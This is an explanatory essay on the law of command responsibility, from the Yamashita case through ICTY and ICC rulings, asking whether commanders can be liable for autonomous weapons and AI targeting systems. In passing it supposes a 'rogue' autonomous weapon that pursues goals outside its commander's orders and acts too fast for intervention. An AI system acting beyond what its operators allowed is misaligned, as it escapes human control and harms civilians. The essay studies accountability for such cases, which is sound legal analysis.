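# Command responsibility and the Yamashita precedent as a model for AI accountability

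## What did the Yamashita case decide?

Command responsibility is the criminal liability of a superior for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. It is part of the law of war, and its best-known precedent is the trial of Tomoyuki Yamashita, the general who commanded Japanese forces in the Philippines in the last year of the Second World War. A United States military commission in Manila convicted him in December 1945 of failing to control his troops. The US Supreme Court let the conviction stand two months later, and lawyers still disagree about what he was guilty of.

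Interest in the case has revived because people are asking who is responsible when a machine does something that would be a crime if a person did it. Such machines include autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention, and AI agents, which pursue a goal through their own sequence of actions with limited human direction. A responsibility gap opens when a machine causes serious harm and no human meets the conditions for blame or liability. Command responsibility appeals to people who want to close that gap because it can hold superiors liable for crimes they neither committed nor ordered.

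An officer who orders a massacre is guilty of it under ordinary legal principles, as Yamashita's own lawyers accepted. The case is harder when an officer merely fails to stop one, because the court has to find fault in an omission. Suppose a captain's soldiers burn a village. If a sergeant told her what they intended and she did nothing, she had knowledge. If she heard nothing because she ignored a week of complaints about the same platoon, she was negligent, since a reasonable officer would have asked. Some courts would go further and treat her as if she knew whatever she would have learned from the complaints, which lawyers call constructive knowledge. If she trained the men well and checked on them daily, but they deceived her, only strict liability, which requires no proof of intent, knowledge or negligence, could convict her.

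### The campaign and the charge

Yamashita took command on 9 October 1944, and American forces landed on the island of Leyte on 20 October. According to the United Nations War Crimes Commission's law report, *Trial of General Tomoyuki Yamashita*, his lawyers told the court that he at first commanded only 120,000 of the about 300,000 Japanese troops on Luzon, the main island. The rest came under him piecemeal. He acquired the naval troops in Manila in the first week of January 1945, but only for operations. He could order them to advance or retreat, but he could not discipline them or replace their officers. By then he had ordered the city's evacuation and had left it himself on 26 December. Rear Admiral Sanji Iwabuchi stayed to fight with some 16,000 sailors. More than 100,000 civilians died in the battle that followed in February and early March, many of them in massacres by Japanese troops.

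The prosecution's list of crimes had 123 items from across the Philippines, although later accounts of the case focus mostly on Manila. The first item was an alleged plan to exterminate much of the population of Batangas province, south of Manila, where the prosecution said more than 25,000 people were killed. Another was the massacre of more than 1,000 civilians in northern Cebu in November 1944. Others covered the starvation of prisoners of war and interned civilians, rape, and the burning of hospitals and churches. One concerned the killing of a single American internee at Los Baños camp.

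Yamashita surrendered on 3 September 1945. On 25 September, the US Army served him with a charge that he had "unlawfully disregarded and failed to discharge his duty as commander" to control his men, "permitting them to commit" atrocities. His lawyers pointed out at once that the army had not alleged he ordered the crimes or knew of them.

### The trial in Manila

Lieutenant General Wilhelm Styer appointed the commission on authority from General Douglas MacArthur, the American commander in the Pacific. Five US Army generals sat as judges and six army officers conducted the defence. A two-thirds vote was enough for a death sentence. The prosecutor told the generals that they were "an executive tribunal" and not a judicial body, and that the Articles of War, the American military code, did not bind them.

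The rules of evidence were loose. On 1 November the generals refused to accept affidavits that no witness corroborated. Four days later they reversed that decision and agreed to admit them, giving each whatever weight they thought it deserved. They also admitted a lot of hearsay.

The timetable also favoured the prosecution. The prosecution filed 64 items on 8 October, and the court adjourned for three weeks. On 29 October, as the hearings began, the prosecution added the remaining 59, all involving new victims and most involving new places. The defence asked for two weeks to prepare, and the generals refused but left room for a later request. When the prosecution closed its case on 20 November, the defence asked again, saying it had worked day and night just to keep up with the new items, and the generals gave it until 8:30 the next morning.

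The court heard 286 witnesses and received 423 exhibits. The defence barely contested that the crimes had happened but disputed Yamashita's connection with them. Two Filipino collaborators linked him to an order to kill the population and destroy Manila. One claimed to have heard Yamashita confirm the order through an interpreter, the grandson of the pro-Japanese general Artemio Ricarte. The grandson denied ever translating such a conversation.

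Stronger evidence came from Yamashita's own headquarters. Hideo Nishiharu, the head of his legal section, testified that on 14 December 1944 he told Yamashita there was no time to try a large number of suspected guerrillas, and that Yamashita nodded. About 600 people were then put to death after an investigation by two officers. Yamashita denied being told this. He swore that he had ordered no ill-treatment and had received no reports of it, and that American attacks had cut him off from his units. He conceded that the prison camps were under his command, and his chief of staff testified that he had never visited one.

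The president of the commission delivered judgment on 7 December 1945. The generals on the commission rejected liability for rank alone, reasoning that it would be absurd to consider a commander a murderer because one of his soldiers commits a murder. But they held that a commander may be criminally liable, depending on the nature of the crimes and the circumstances, if such crimes are widespread and he makes no effective attempt to "discover and control" them.

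The commission found that Japanese forces under Yamashita had committed atrocities throughout the Philippines, in many cases under the methodical supervision of officers and non-commissioned officers. It also found that Yamashita had "failed to provide effective control" of his troops as the circumstances required. Here "effective control" was something he had failed to provide, whereas in later law it is a power the prosecution must prove the commander had. The commission sentenced him to hang on these two findings. It made no finding that he had ordered the crimes or known of them.

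Five of Yamashita's lawyers asked Styer and MacArthur for clemency. They argued that the conduct in the second finding was at worst unintentional ordinary negligence, and that the commission had "created a new crime" by sentencing a man to hang for it. Both generals confirmed the sentence.

### The Supreme Court

Yamashita's lawyers petitioned the Supreme Court of the Philippines without success, then turned to the US Supreme Court. They sought habeas corpus, a remedy that lets a court test whether a prisoner's detention is lawful, and that choice limited what the justices could do. The Court heard argument on 7 January 1946 and ruled on 4 February, by six votes to two according to Ballotpedia's *In re Yamashita (1946)*. Justice Robert Jackson, who was prosecuting at Nuremberg, took no part.

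Chief Justice Harlan Fiske Stone, writing for the majority, held that the army had lawfully created the commission and that the safeguards in the Articles of War and the Geneva Convention on prisoners of war did not apply to a trial for war crimes. The remaining question was whether the charge described a violation of the law of war.

*United States, In re Yamashita*, published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), reprints the central passages of Stone's answer. Stone reasoned that the law of war exists to protect civilians and prisoners, and that it would largely fail if the commander of an invading army could neglect their protection with impunity. He then cited the Hague Convention of 1907, which grants the rights of lawful belligerents only to forces under "a person responsible for his subordinates" and requires an occupying commander to do all in his power to restore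 public order and safety. From these and similar provisions, he derived a commander's duty to protect civilians and prisoners by measures "within his power and appropriate in the circumstances". He therefore concluded that a charge that Yamashita had breached that duty was valid.

"We do not weigh the evidence", Stone added. He noted that nobody was contending before the Court that the commission had blamed Yamashita for failing to do things beyond his control. This is odd, because his main defence at trial had been that control was impossible. The ruling therefore settles that a commander's failure to control his troops can be a war crime, but the Court left it to the commission's five generals to decide whether Yamashita had committed it.

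Justice Frank Murphy objected to the charge itself. He wrote that American forces had done everything possible to destroy Yamashita's communications and control over his men, and that American officers were now condemning him for the resulting disorder. He called the offence "the crime of inefficiency in controlling your troops". He knew of no rule of international law that defined the duties of a commander under constant and overwhelming assault, and he distrusted any victor's estimate of what the loser could have done. He also rejected Stone's reading of the treaties, arguing that "responsible" in the Hague text probably meant answerable to some higher authority. Murphy did not think commanders were immune, and said the problem would have been "entirely different" if there had been some element of knowledge or a direct connection with the atrocities.

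His objection is strong for Manila in February 1945 but weaker for the executions of December 1944, which Nishiharu placed in Yamashita's headquarters, weeks before American troops landed on Luzon.

Justice Wiley Rutledge wrote mainly about the fairness of the trial. He believed the Fifth Amendment guaranteed due process to anyone the United States tried, including an enemy general. He objected that accusations were added late, that the commission refused the defence more time, and that a capital conviction rested partly on affidavits and hearsay. He also complained that the offence stayed vague from the charge to the verdict. It was unclear whether the generals had convicted Yamashita of knowingly leaving his troops unrestrained or of negligently failing to find out what they were doing.

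On 11 February 1946, in *Application of Homma*, the U.S. Supreme Court relied on its week-old *Yamashita* ruling to reject a petition from General Masaharu Homma, an earlier Japanese commander in the Philippines. Murphy and Rutledge dissented again. The U.S. Army hanged Yamashita at Los Baños on 23 February.

### What the case stands for

The vagueness that troubled Rutledge caused the long dispute over the "Yamashita standard", which began among the participants. A. Frank Reel, one of the defence lawyers, wrote a book arguing that the army had tried Yamashita irregularly and executed him unjustly. In November 1949, according to the Library of Congress's *Yamashita summary*, Brigadier General Courtney Whitney answered with a memorandum objecting to Reel's use of the dissents. The central question, which the ICRC still puts to students, is whether the commander must know that his subordinates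 are going to commit a crime, or whether it is enough that he has information from which he should have concluded it.

On the harshest reading, the Yamashita case imposes strict liability for rank. Defence counsel offered this reading before the first witness appeared, arguing that the prosecution was accusing Yamashita "solely of having been something", namely the commander. The best evidence for this reading is what the judgment omits. The generals who tried him accepted that the defence had established the difficulties he faced, but they made no finding on whether he knew of the crimes and never named a step that he could have taken and did not.

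Some modern commentary, such as that of the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, follows this line and presents Yamashita as a man who died for a massacre that a subordinate carried out against his order and without his knowledge. That fairly describes the killings by sailors in Manila, but it leaves out Batangas, the camps and the military police. The Cato commentary also wrongly lists atrocities in Singapore among the crimes at the trial, when the charge covered only the Philippines. The strict liability reading has force as a complaint about how the army treated Yamashita, but it states the rule poorly because it contradicts what both tribunals wrote. The generals called guilt by rank absurd, and Stone confined the duty to measures within the commander's power.

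Others read the verdict as a finding that Yamashita actually knew of the crimes, which the generals inferred from their scale. The prosecutor argued in his opening that the atrocities were so notorious and so constant that Yamashita must have known of them if he was making any effort to do his job. The finding that officers had supervised many of the killings also supports this reading, because crimes that pass through a chain of command are harder to hide from the commander at the top. *Trial of General Tomoyuki Yamashita*, in notes by UN lawyers, suggests that crimes so widespread could count as prima facie evidence of knowledge, meaning evidence that suffices unless the accused rebuts it.

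Defence counsel made the serious objection that a court should convict a man on what the prosecution proves he knew, and that soldiers who break their general's orders do not report it to him. The text of the decision is also a difficulty, because the generals attributed the inference to the prosecution and did not adopt it in their findings.

The judgment's wording best supports a duty to inquire. The generals wrote of an effective attempt to "discover" crimes as well as to control them, which implies that a commander must look for crimes he does not already know about. They remarked that Japanese senior commanders, who testified that they made no personal inspections, seemed to operate "in a vacuum". The prosecution had made the same argument in its closing speech, calling the case one of criminal negligence. The prosecutor said that if Yamashita did not know what his military police were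 doing, that was his fault. He compared a commander to anyone who controls a "dangerous instrumentality" and fails to take due care to protect others from it, an analogy that fits a machine better than an army.

Courts of the time disagreed on whether superiors had a duty to find out about their subordinates' crimes. In 1947 an American tribunal at Nuremberg convicted Karl Brandt, who held high authority over Germany's medical services, partly because "the slightest investigation" would have shown him that doctors were experimenting on prisoners without their consent. Another tribunal there that year cleared Field Marshal Erhard Milch of responsibility for medical experiments because he had not known they were criminal, and it did not ask whether he should have found out. The UN lawyers concluded only that Yamashita "either knew or had the means of knowing", without saying which, and they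 judged the law to be still unsettled. Later treaties and courts narrowed the standard.

A duty to inquire does not fully answer Murphy's objection, since an army under bombardment may have no way to inquire. *Trial of General Tomoyuki Yamashita* quotes Quincy Wright, an American scholar of international law, who thought the issue was close. He argued that commanders must discipline their forces beforehand, so that the men obey the rules of war even when their commander has largely lost the practical ability to control them.

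## What must be proved against a commander today?

A prosecutor who charges a commander today must first prove that a subordinate committed a crime, called the underlying crime. The prosecutor must then prove that the commander had effective control over the subordinate, that he knew of the crime or the law treats him as having known, and that he failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish it. The judges who convicted the Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić in 2016 set out the law this way, in a passage reprinted by Case Matrix Network, which publishes guides to international criminal law.

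### From Nuremberg to The Hague

American tribunals at Nuremberg began to narrow the doctrine in 1948. In the Hostages case, the judges convicted Field Marshal Wilhelm List, the German commander in south-eastern Europe, over the killing of thousands of civilians in reprisal for attacks by unknown people. They found that reports made to List himself gave him notice and that he never once called those responsible to account. *Prosecutor v. Tihomir Blaskic* (2004), a judgment of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, quotes these findings.

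Later that year, the judges in the High Command case required a "personal dereliction" by the commander. Either the crime had to be directly traceable to him, or his failure to supervise had to amount to criminal negligence. They defined this negligence as a "wanton, immoral disregard" of what his subordinates were doing, which is far worse than carelessness.

In 1971 the US Army court-martialled one of its own officers, Captain Ernest Medina, who commanded the company that massacred villagers at My Lai, in Vietnam, in March 1968. Medina testified that he had not realised his men were out of control until the killing was well under way. The military judge instructed the jury that Medina was liable as a commander only if he actually knew that his men were killing civilians, or were about to, and wrongfully failed to act. The army's own field manual set a broader standard, which also covered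 a commander who should have known from reports or by other means. The jury acquitted Medina in about an hour. The contrast with Yamashita's case is hard to defend, because the same army hanged him without any finding that he knew of his troops' crimes.

In 1977 states wrote the doctrine into Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Article 87 requires commanders to prevent, suppress and report breaches by their subordinates. Under *Article 86* (ICRC, 1977), superiors are responsible if they either knew of a breach or had information that should have enabled them to conclude that it was happening or going to happen, and they did not take all feasible measures within their power. The negotiators had dropped the phrase "should have known", according to a document in the ICC's records.

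The UN Security Council created the ICTY in 1993. Article 7(3) of its statute covers a superior who "knew or had reason to know" of a subordinate's crime, and the statute of the Rwanda tribunal uses the same words. The 1998 Rome Statute, which established the International Criminal Court (ICC), sets separate tests of knowledge for military commanders and civilian superiors in Article 28.

### Effective control

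Effective control is the material ability to prevent or punish a subordinate's crimes, whatever the formal rank. According to Northeastern University School of Law, the ICTY first applied command responsibility in the trial over Čelebići, a prison camp in Bosnia where Bosnian Serb detainees were murdered and tortured. The judges convicted Zdravko Mucić because he ran the camp in practice. They acquitted Zejnil Delalić, a military coordinator in the area, because he lacked sufficient command over the camp and its guards, according to a case summary in the Global Health and Human Rights Database. The prosecution argued on appeal that substantial influence should be enough, but the appeal judges found too little support for that in state practice or earlier cases, as recorded in *Effective control v. substantial influence*, part of the case-law database of the IRMCT, the ICTY's successor.

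The case of General Enver Hadžihasanović shows how strict the test can be. His corps of the Bosnian army fought alongside the El Mujahedin detachment, a unit of mostly foreign volunteers. The trial judges reasoned that the corps had to answer for the detachment because it had chosen to use it in combat and had benefited from it, and that nobody else had authority over it. The appeal judges rejected this in 2008. According to IRMCT's *Superior responsibility*, they found that fighting together shows only cooperation, that benefiting from a unit does not prove control of it, and that control "cannot be established by process of elimination". A general who uses a force that nobody controls may be liable in some other way, but not under command responsibility.

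Formal authority is only some evidence of effective control, which the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt. Judges must also consider whatever might have impeded the commander. IRMCT's *Indicators of effective control* explains that a commander who could not do what was necessary to prevent or punish crimes did not have effective control. Yamashita's defence that control was impossible would therefore challenge the first element of the case against him. The prosecution would have most difficulty with the sailors in Manila, whom he could not discipline. It might answer that the power to start proceedings against offenders also counts towards control, as the judges in Blaškić's appeal accepted.

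### Knowledge

Under the Čelebići appeal judgment of 2001, the captain who ignored a week of complaints about a platoon that then burned a village "had reason to know", because she had general information that put her on notice of possible crimes. IRMCT's *Had reason to know standard* collects the relevant passages. The information need not describe a particular crime. A report that some soldiers are violent or unstable, or were drinking before a mission, may be enough, even if the commander never read it. But if the captain received no complaints because she had never arranged to receive any, she is not liable. The judges held that neglecting to acquire knowledge is not an offence under the ICTY's statute.

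Tihomir Blaškić's case tested that limit. He commanded Bosnian Croat forces in central Bosnia, and in 2000 the trial judges sentenced him to 45 years, mainly for ordering crimes. They also held that a commander cannot plead ignorance if his own negligence caused it. Blaškić objected that this invented a crime of "negligent murder". The prosecution conceded that the judges had wrongly read "had reason to know" as covering "should have known". In 2004 the ICTY's appeal judges restored the Čelebići rule and endorsed a warning from the Rwanda tribunal that talk of negligence in command responsibility leads to "confusion of thought". They cut his sentence to nine years, mostly because new evidence had undermined the findings that he ordered crimes.

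This rule favours a commander who arranges to hear nothing, which is an obvious weakness. Later judgments reduced the problem by requiring commanders to follow up even a modest warning. General Pavle Strugar's forces had shelled the Old Town of Dubrovnik before they attacked a nearby position in 1991. The trial judges accepted that he knew of a real risk that they would shell the Old Town again, but thought the law required a strong one. In 2008 the appeal judges overruled them, holding that information is sufficient if it is alarming enough to justify further inquiry.

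By contrast, a commander who gives an order is liable for a resulting crime only if he was aware of a "substantial likelihood" that someone would commit it in carrying out the order. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) misses this difference. It cites a remark in Blaškić's appeal that knowledge of any risk, however low, is not enough, and applies it to command responsibility, although the judges were discussing orders. The paper's separate point, that a machine may act before any warning reaches a commander, does not depend on that remark.

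The warning a commander receives must also concern the type of crime charged. In the case of Milorad Krnojelac, who ran a prison, the appeal judges held that knowing of beatings alone did not give him reason to know of torture. He also had to have some information that the guards were beating people for one of the purposes that make it torture, such as extracting a confession.

The Rome Statute is stricter with military commanders than with civilian superiors. Under the text in Public.Law's *Rome Statute*, a military commander is liable if, "owing to the circumstances at the time", he should have known about the crimes. In 2009 ICC judges interpreted this as a duty to find out what troops are doing, even without a warning. That interpretation brings back the Yamashita judgment's duty to "discover" crimes. For civilian superiors, the text reproduced in the University of Nottingham's *Superior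 / subordinate relationship (military)* requires that they knew about the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. The crimes must also concern activities within the superior's responsibility and control.

Actual knowledge satisfies all four rules. They differ on what else will do:

| Rule | Test short of actual knowledge | Is a superior liable if he had no warning and never asked? |
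|---|---|---|
| Protocol I, Article 86 | "had information which should have enabled them to conclude" that a breach was occurring or coming | Probably not |
| ICTY, Article 7(3) | "had reason to know" | No |
| ICC, military commanders | "should have known" | Possibly |
| ICC, civilian superiors | "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" the crimes | No |

Lawyers do not fully agree about the knowledge standard in customary law, which binds states whatever treaties they have joined. The ICRC states the customary rule as "knew, or had reason to know", but it also says that a superior who fails to keep himself informed can be liable.

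The Rome Statute introduced the separate test for civilians. The Rwanda tribunal applied the military test to Ferdinand Nahimana, a founder of the radio station RTLM, whose journalists incited the killing of Tutsi in 1994. The tribunal's appeal judges found that he had at least reason to know of a significant risk of incitement. Under the Rome Statute, a prosecutor who could not prove actual knowledge would have to show that Nahimana consciously ignored clear information.

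### Necessary and reasonable measures

A commander has to take only the measures within his powers, and judges decide from the evidence which measures those were. One part of Hadžihasanović's case concerned crimes soldiers committed at a furniture showroom in Bugojno. The appeal judges accepted disciplinary sanctions and a report to the local civilian prosecutor as sufficient, although a military prosecutor would probably have been the better choice. They did not hold the general responsible for what the prosecutor did next.

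Preventing and punishing are separate duties. A commander who had reason to know that a crime was coming "cannot make up for his failure to act" by punishing the offenders afterwards, in the words of a judgment quoted by Case Matrix Network. He can also be guilty of failing to punish a crime he had no chance to prevent. The ICTY did not generally require proof that the commander's failure caused the crime, because a failure to punish comes too late to cause it.

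### Orić and the underlying crime

Naser Orić commanded Bosnian Muslim forces in Srebrenica. In 2006 the trial judges sentenced him to two years for failing to prevent the murder and cruel treatment of Serb detainees. His lawyers did not dispute that the crimes had happened, but linking them to Orić was difficult because the judges never found that the guards and outsiders who beat and killed the detainees were his subordinates. They identified one culpable subordinate, Atif Krdžić, who headed the military police in charge of the detention, and called him "ultimately responsible".

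ICTY's *Appeals Judgement Summary For Naser Orić* (2008) gives two reasons why the appeal judges reversed the conviction. The trial judges had not said what crime Krdžić himself committed. They had also asked whether Orić knew of the killings, rather than whether he knew or had reason to know of Krdžić's criminal conduct. The prosecution suggested that Krdžić had aided the killers by doing nothing. But aiding requires a substantial effect on the crime, and the trial judges had found only that Krdžić's absence from the buildings coincided with more killings. When the appeal judges asked for evidence that would fill the gaps, the prosecution could not point to any, so the judges acquitted Orić.

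The rule is easier to satisfy than the result suggests. In the full judgment, the ICTY (2008) accepted that the subordinate may be several ranks below the commander and may have taken part in the crime in any way the statute covers, including by helping others. But there must be a subordinate who is criminally responsible, which is a problem if the subordinate is a machine.

### Bemba and the ICC since

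In October 2002 Jean-Pierre Bemba, the leader of a Congolese rebel movement, sent about 1,500 soldiers into the Central African Republic to help its president resist a coup. The soldiers murdered and raped civilians and looted their property. ICC judges convicted Bemba in March 2016, the court's first conviction under Article 28, and sentenced him to 18 years. They found that he actually knew of the crimes, so they did not rely on the "should have known" test. Bemba had set up inquiries and put a few soldiers on trial for looting, but the judges found these measures grossly inadequate. They also found that he could have investigated properly or withdrawn the troops sooner.

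The International Criminal Court's appeal judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba in June 2018 by three votes to two. The majority held that the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulties he faced as a remote commander with troops in a foreign country. It also held that they had wrongly counted against him the shortcomings of inquiries that other people carried out, and his wish to protect his movement's reputation. The majority said that a commander need not take every conceivable measure, and that a court must identify what he should have done in practice. The two dissenters thought that the evidence supported the conviction and that the majority had shown the trial judges too little deference.

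The majority was right to demand specifics, and the Yamashita judgment would not have met that demand. The majority's application of it to Bemba is less convincing, because the trial judges had found that he was in regular contact with his officers in the field and had the power to bring the troops home.

The appeal also left causation unsettled. Article 28 makes a commander responsible for crimes committed by his forces "as a result of" his failure to exercise control properly. The trial judges took this to require a causal link, but not proof that the crimes would not have happened otherwise. The appeal judges disagreed with one another in separate opinions. A commentator on the ICC Forum argues that no causal link is required, because "as a result of" may mean only that the commander's responsibility results from his failure. That reading is grammatically possible, but it means the phrase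 adds little, since the rest of the article already makes him responsible for failing to act.

Since then the ICC has used Article 28 mostly as an additional or alternative basis for charges. It convicted the Congolese commander Bosco Ntaganda in 2019 as a perpetrator, although prosecutors had also charged him as a commander. In March 2023 it issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin over the deportation of Ukrainian children, alleging both that he committed the crime and that he failed to control civilian and military subordinates. In 2024 it issued warrants for senior Russian officers over strikes on Ukraine's power grid, again combining both kinds of allegation.

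The court relied on the civilian rule more directly in November 2024, when it issued warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. On the charge of directing attacks against civilians in Gaza, the judges cited only the two men's responsibility as civilian superiors, and found enough material to support the charge for two incidents. A warrant requires only reasonable grounds to believe that the suspect committed a crime, a much lower standard than proof at trial.

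### Guilty of what?

Courts have not settled what a convicted superior is guilty of. Meloni (2007) asks whether he should be convicted of the crime he failed to prevent or punish, or only of the failure. If command responsibility is a mode of liability, meaning a way of taking part in someone else's crime, a commander whose soldiers commit murder is guilty of murder. If it is a separate offence, he is guilty of neglecting his duty, and the murders show how serious the neglect was.

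The wording of Article 28 favours treating command responsibility as a mode of liability, since it makes the commander responsible "for crimes" committed by his forces. ICTY judges were inconsistent. Some wrote that they were punishing the commander's own failure and not his subordinates' crimes, but they still entered convictions for murder and cruel treatment. In sentencing, they weighed the gravity of both the underlying crime and the commander's own conduct.

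The main objection to treating the commander as a party to the crime is that it overstates his guilt. Murder requires intent or something close to it, and a commander who should have known of a murder may have had neither. The problem is plainer with genocide, because under the Rwanda tribunal's case law a superior can be convicted of it if he knew or had reason to know that his subordinate intended to destroy a group, even if he did not share that intent. Treating the commander as a party is also awkward when he failed to punish a crime, because he may have learned of it only after it was over.

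Defenders can reply that judges correct for this at sentencing. At the Čelebići trial, as the ICTY records, Mucić received seven years, while his deputy received twenty and a guard fifteen for crimes they had committed personally. But a lighter sentence does not change the crime named in the conviction. The objection is much weaker when a commander knew a massacre was coming and could have stopped it, because his decision not to act contributed to the deaths.

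German law draws the line roughly there. Since 2002 it has punished a superior who knowingly fails to prevent a subordinate's international crime as if he had committed the crime himself. Failing to supervise subordinates properly and failing to report a crime are separate offences. The first carries a maximum of five years in prison, or three if the superior was negligent. Among ICC member states, Case Matrix Network counted at least 16 that had adopted all or many of Article 28's requirements for military commanders, and at least 50 others with some provision for punishing commanders.

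## Is a commander liable for what an autonomous weapon does?

Suppose a sergeant under a colonel's command marks out a search area, sets a time limit and launches an autonomous drone whose software recognises armoured vehicles. The drone attacks a bus and kills eleven civilians. Under the rule in the Orić case, command responsibility makes the colonel liable only if one of her subordinates is criminally responsible for the deaths. Her liability therefore depends first on what the sergeant knew and intended.

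If the sergeant knew that the software mistook buses for troop carriers, and drew the search area around a bus route in order to kill the passengers, he is guilty of the war crime of attacking civilians, with the drone as his weapon. The colonel is also liable under command responsibility if the prosecution proves the doctrine's other elements against her. Spadaro (2023) accepts this in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, despite opposing the doctrine's extension to machines. The doctrine could also apply to the superior of a programmer who committed a war crime through the weapon's design, although a prosecutor would have to connect the programmer's work to the armed conflict and to the deaths.

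Now suppose the sergeant meant no harm, but the colonel had read two reports of the same drones attacking buses and neither grounded the drones nor told him. Because the sergeant committed no crime, the colonel is not liable under command responsibility, although she is plainly the person most at fault.

A prosecutor might still charge her directly for sending the drones out, but her state of mind would be difficult to prove. The Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge, and ICC judges have interpreted this to mean virtual certainty that the result will follow. A colonel who knew that the drones attacked nearly every bus they met would come close to that, but knowing of two errors in a hundred flights would not be enough. Protocol I is less demanding. It treats "wilfully" attacking civilians as a grave breach, and the ICRC's commentary counts recklessness as wilful. If the sergeant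 had read the reports as well, a court applying that standard might convict him, and then command responsibility could reach the colonel in the ordinary way. Spadaro reasons that a first malfunction puts both of them on notice, and that the superior may then have to withdraw the weapon until someone has fixed it.

The drone may instead have passed its tests, flown for months without an error, and then attacked the bus because of a fault nobody had seen before. In that case, neither the sergeant nor the colonel is guilty of anything. Treating the drone as a soldier would not make the colonel guilty, because she neither knew nor should have known what it would do, so only strict liability could convict her. The proposals to extend command responsibility therefore matter most for the colonel who ignored the reports.

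### Treating the weapon as a soldier

Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, argue that the doctrine can cover the weapon itself. They write about software such as Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant. Its operators could not contact it once it was inside. Most of the paper's reasoning applies equally to drones. They think a commander's relationship with an autonomous weapon "resembles and replicates" her relationship with soldiers. Soldiers make their own decisions but still count as subordinates because they act within a system of orders, supervision and correction. An autonomous weapon operates within the same system, although the commander controls it by technical means.

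On this view, the colonel has effective control if she can limit where the drone flies, monitor it and call it back. Her control becomes doubtful if the drone acts too fast for her to intervene or loses contact with her. She has no control if it pursues a goal outside her orders. Buchan and Tsagourias call such a drone a rogue weapon and accept that command responsibility does not cover it. This is a large concession because it means the doctrine works less well as weapons become more autonomous.

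Spadaro objects that control of a tool differs in kind from authority over a person. Commanders can withdraw, replace or redirect any weapon, but that does not make the weapon a subordinate. The signs of effective control that ICC judges listed in Bemba's case include the power to promote and discipline, which makes no sense for a machine. Military training also relies on soldiers' common sense and basic morality, which a drone lacks.

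A colonel who can ground a drone has the material ability to prevent its next attack. But the Rome Statute refers to "forces" and "subordinates", which courts have so far taken to mean people. It also forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy, and Buchan and Tsagourias openly argue by analogy.

The underlying crime is a bigger obstacle. A war crime normally requires both a prohibited act and a particular state of mind, called the mental element. Buchan and Tsagourias consider whether software could have the mental element, since it can register that an attack will destroy its target. They prefer the simpler solution of treating the prohibited act alone as a crime for the purposes of command responsibility. The drone's attack on civilians would then count as a crime even if nobody had a guilty mind.

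Their first reason is that a commander can be liable for crimes by unidentified soldiers, whose state of mind a court cannot examine. Second, her duty to prevent a crime begins before the crime is complete. Third, she is liable if she fails to stop a mentally ill soldier from killing civilians, even though the soldier has a defence. Finally, they regard command responsibility as punishment for neglecting a duty rather than for taking part in someone else's crime.

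The first two reasons are weak. If unidentified soldiers line up forty prisoners and shoot them, a court can infer that they meant to kill, but it cannot infer intent in a drone. The commander's duty to act begins early, but Orić's acquittal shows that convicting a commander still requires a guilty subordinate. Spadaro replies to the example of the mentally ill soldier that such excuses are exceptional, whereas a machine can never form a guilty mind.

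The argument from neglect of duty is better, because a colonel who ignores reports has neglected her duty whether a soldier or a drone does the killing. But the ICTY's judges often described command responsibility as liability for neglect of duty, and they still acquitted Orić.

Spadaro also points out that nobody can punish a drone or hand it over to prosecutors, and concludes that the colonel never had effective control. This goes too far, since the test is the ability to prevent *or* punish, and she could prevent. On the duty to punish, Buchan and Tsagourias answer that the Rome Statute uses the word "repress", which can mean to restrain, so the colonel could do her duty by repairing the drone or taking it out of service.

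Spadaro's position is the stronger statement of current law, mainly because command responsibility requires an underlying crime by a subordinate. States could remove that requirement, but Spadaro doubts that they should. He argues that anyone nominally in control of a weapon would then be liable for negligence, which would conflict with the principle that there is no punishment without fault. This argument seems hasty, because negligence is a kind of fault, though a lesser one. A separate offence of careless use of autonomous weapons, modelled on Germany's offence of negligent supervision, would cover the colonel who ignored the reports without treating the drone as a soldier.

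### Digital subordinates

Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, apply a similar idea to decision-support systems, which recommend targets or actions to a human who formally decides. They call such a system a "digital subordinate". Its commander would have to make sure it is designed and tested to comply with the law of war, and then monitor it. Because software can't be punished, discipline would fall on the humans behind the system. Scharf and Bazzy would also treat developers, procurement officers and operators as commanders, because they all influence which targets the system recommends.

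Scharf and Bazzy's case study is Israel's use of two systems in Gaza. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to attack. Lavender scores people from 1 to 100 on how closely they resemble known militants. Scharf and Bazzy cite reports by *+972 Magazine* and Local Call that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 men as possible militants and was wrong in about one case in ten. Analysts often spent only about twenty seconds on each name, mainly to check that the target was male.

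In a statement to the *Guardian* in April 2024, the Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants, described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to verify independently that each target was lawful.

Even if the reports are accurate, a digital subordinate seems to add little, because there was already a human subordinate, the analyst who approved the target. If the analyst is guilty of a war crime, his commander may be liable under the existing rules. If he made an honest mistake, the commander is in the same position as the colonel with the innocent sergeant. Putting the software in the analyst's place does not help, because it has no guilty mind either. Scharf and Bazzy write that AI lacks "the capacity for agency or intent", which leaves open whose crime the commander failed to prevent.

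A court would need no new doctrine to judge the Israeli strike that killed Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander, in late 2023. The Israeli military used an experimental AI tool to estimate his location from his phone calls. Officers approved the strike despite internal warnings that it would require destroying several apartment buildings, and it also killed more than 125 civilians. On that account, the officers knew the likely harm, so a court could ask whether their own decision was lawful without treating the software as anyone's subordinate.

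The proposal's broad definition of a commander is its weakest part. A procurement officer who bought the colonel's drones cannot ground them, and a developer who left the project a year ago cannot discipline the sergeant. Both may have had great influence over the weapon, but influence is not enough under the Čelebići ruling, and the Hadžihasanović case rules out naming a developer as commander just to fill a gap in accountability.

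Buchan and Tsagourias are willing to call the weapon a subordinate, but they do not extend command responsibility to manufacturers, developers or the officials who authorise a weapon for military use. They would include a programmer outside the chain of command only in very exceptional cases, for example if he set the scenarios under which the weapon operates and the commander relied on them without question.

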